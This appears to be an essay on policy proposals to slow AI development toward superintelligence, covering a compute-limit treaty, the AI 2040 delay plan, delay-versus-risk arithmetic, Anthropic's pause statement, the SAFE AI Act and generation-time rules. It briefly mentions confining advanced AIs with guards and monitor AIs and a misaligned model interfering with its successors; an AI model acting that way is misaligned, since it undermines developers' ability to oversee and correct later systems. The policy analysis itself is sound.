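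Under the proposed treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that prohibits any training run of more than 10^24 calculations and monitors any above 10^22. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train, so the ban would cover models much weaker than today's best. Any group of more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict some research, because better algorithms let people train a more capable AI with the same number of calculations. Inspectors would find it much harder to detect banned research by a few people than to count chips.

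Scher and colleagues admit that their treaty would mean giving up useful AI and America's lead, hurting the industry and financial markets, and creating some openings for authoritarian control. They think racing is worse. They also say the political will for the treaty doesn't yet exist.

### Superintelligence in 2040

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a plan to delay superintelligence instead of imposing an open-ended ban. It describes what the group's forecasters think should happen, not what they expect. In their scenario, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if nobody intervened, but the United States and China agree to delay it until 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the forecasters, told Axios' *First look* that development would then take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year".

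The two governments would take control of the supply of new chips and track down existing ones. The forecasters think the governments could find 98.5% of the existing chips. Licensed data centres would house the chips, and each side would inspect the other's centres. The governments would raise a shared limit on AI capabilities together, then stop in the mid-2030s at AI about as able as the most brilliant people. Guards and other AIs would confine these systems, which would work on making their successors safe.

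Alexander, who did some of the writing, explains why the plan doesn't wait for fifty years. Arms-control deals tend to collapse, and better technology would eventually let people build dangerous AI on equipment that is easy to hide. A country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might also reach its own intelligence explosion after somewhat more than a decade.

Forethought is sympathetic to the plan but worries about what happens if the deal fails. Software progress would pause while the world kept making chips, so there would be about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that every tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

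The plan's answer is to put each country's data centres where the other can destroy them. Forethought doubts that a government would destroy the other's data centres, because it would lose its own in return and might still lose the race. Forethought leans towards stopping the growth of hardware and letting software improve slowly, though it isn't sure that this is safer. The objection is serious, because a plan that lengthens takeoff when everyone cooperates could make it far shorter if they stop cooperating.

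Other critics doubt that the proposal is politically realistic. One reader of *AI 2040* thought a government that believed in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them privately owned under a treaty. Daniel Kokotajlo told Axios that it is worth recommending what would be good even if the audience probably won't listen.

### How much delay does one percent justify?

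Suppose that superintelligence is ready now, and that it would lengthen people's lives as much as Bostrom supposes. His formula, with today's actual death rate, shows how far a delay must reduce the risk before it raises the life expectancy of people already alive:

| Delay | Reduction in risk needed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 0.3 percentage points |
| 1 year | 0.7 points |
| 10 years | 6.6 points |
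| 30 years | 18.5 points |

The last two figures are too low, because people would get older while they waited.

On this basis, a one-percent risk justifies a delay of a year and a half, far less than a ten-year plan or a ban lasting decades. Most people who propose these measures think the risk is much higher. Cutting the risk from 75% to 40%, for instance, would easily justify a ten-year delay. A campaigner who really thinks the risk is one percent and wants a long ban has to use another argument, such as the interests of later generations or people's right not to have companies gamble with their lives.

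The table overstates what would be lost under the 2040 plan, because AI could still do a great deal during the delay. Alexander imagines a cure for cancer by 2035. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten replied that if Alexander is wrong about how quickly AI is advancing, slowing it down would delay some useful inventions for no reason. But if superintelligence was not coming soon anyway, the delay would not deprive anyone of the centuries of extra life that Bostrom hopes for.

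### Slowing the loop itself

In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. It expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Such a deal would have to cover laboratories in several countries and specify what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, and a developer that secretly continued could take the lead. Anthropic thinks a company that paused alone would mostly change who leads. It gives no probability of catastrophe, and says only that self-improvement could come sooner than most institutions are ready for.

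Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, doubts that Anthropic is sincere. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* that Giansiracusa sees "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that the company had filed to sell shares to the public only days before its announcement. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft law the company circulated in October was much weaker than a rival bill. I find the weak draft better evidence of insincerity than the timing of the share filing, because Anthropic could support a strong law without waiting for its competitors.

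More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies have also asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI development. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could start alone. It estimates that Chinese companies are four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American ones halted, partly because they learn so much from American models.

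If regulators could run it well, the AI Futures Project would prefer a limit on risk, such as an existential risk below 1% a month for each company. At exactly 1% a month, three companies would together reach a 40% chance of catastrophe in about 17 months. The AI Futures Project calls this limit "enormously high" and compares it with the one-in-a-billion limit for aircraft, but thinks even 1% might be extremely hard to achieve during an intelligence explosion. So people who are very worried about AI are proposing to allow, every month, a risk that campaigners consider too high to take once, because they think the alternative is a 75% risk. The rule also requires assessors to put a number on the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably.

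The Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act would control the pace more directly. Two Democrats and a Republican released an outline on 19 November, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The later draft would let the government's AI testing centre make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities". The centre could also require human oversight, and Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Government evaluators would test models before companies used them internally. That matters a great deal if takeoff is short, because a whole takeoff could happen inside a laboratory before it released anything. A rival bill, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release.

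The draft doesn't specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe. Its 18-month delay makes sense only if takeoff is slow or still some way off, though the power to order an emergency halt would take effect almost immediately.

Another of the AI Futures Project's rules would let companies use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. People could support this rule without agreeing on how fast AI will progress. If progress is slow, the rule would have little effect, because a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as the newest one, but it would slow fast progress a lot. It would set a legal minimum for generation time, the time it takes to go once around the loop, so six generations would take at least four and a half years. It would also delay when a misaligned model could interfere with its successors. But the rule would be harder to enforce,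 because auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research, and foreign laboratories could ignore it.

Ord's suggestion that laboratories report their generation times is the most modest of these proposals. It doesn't depend on any particular speed or risk, and it would not slow anyone down. Companies would have to agree on which loop to measure, since some run far faster than others. But if a company reported that its generation time had fallen from six months to three, a takeoff of six generations would last 18 months instead of three years. A government that needs six months to write a rule would then know it had to start writing.
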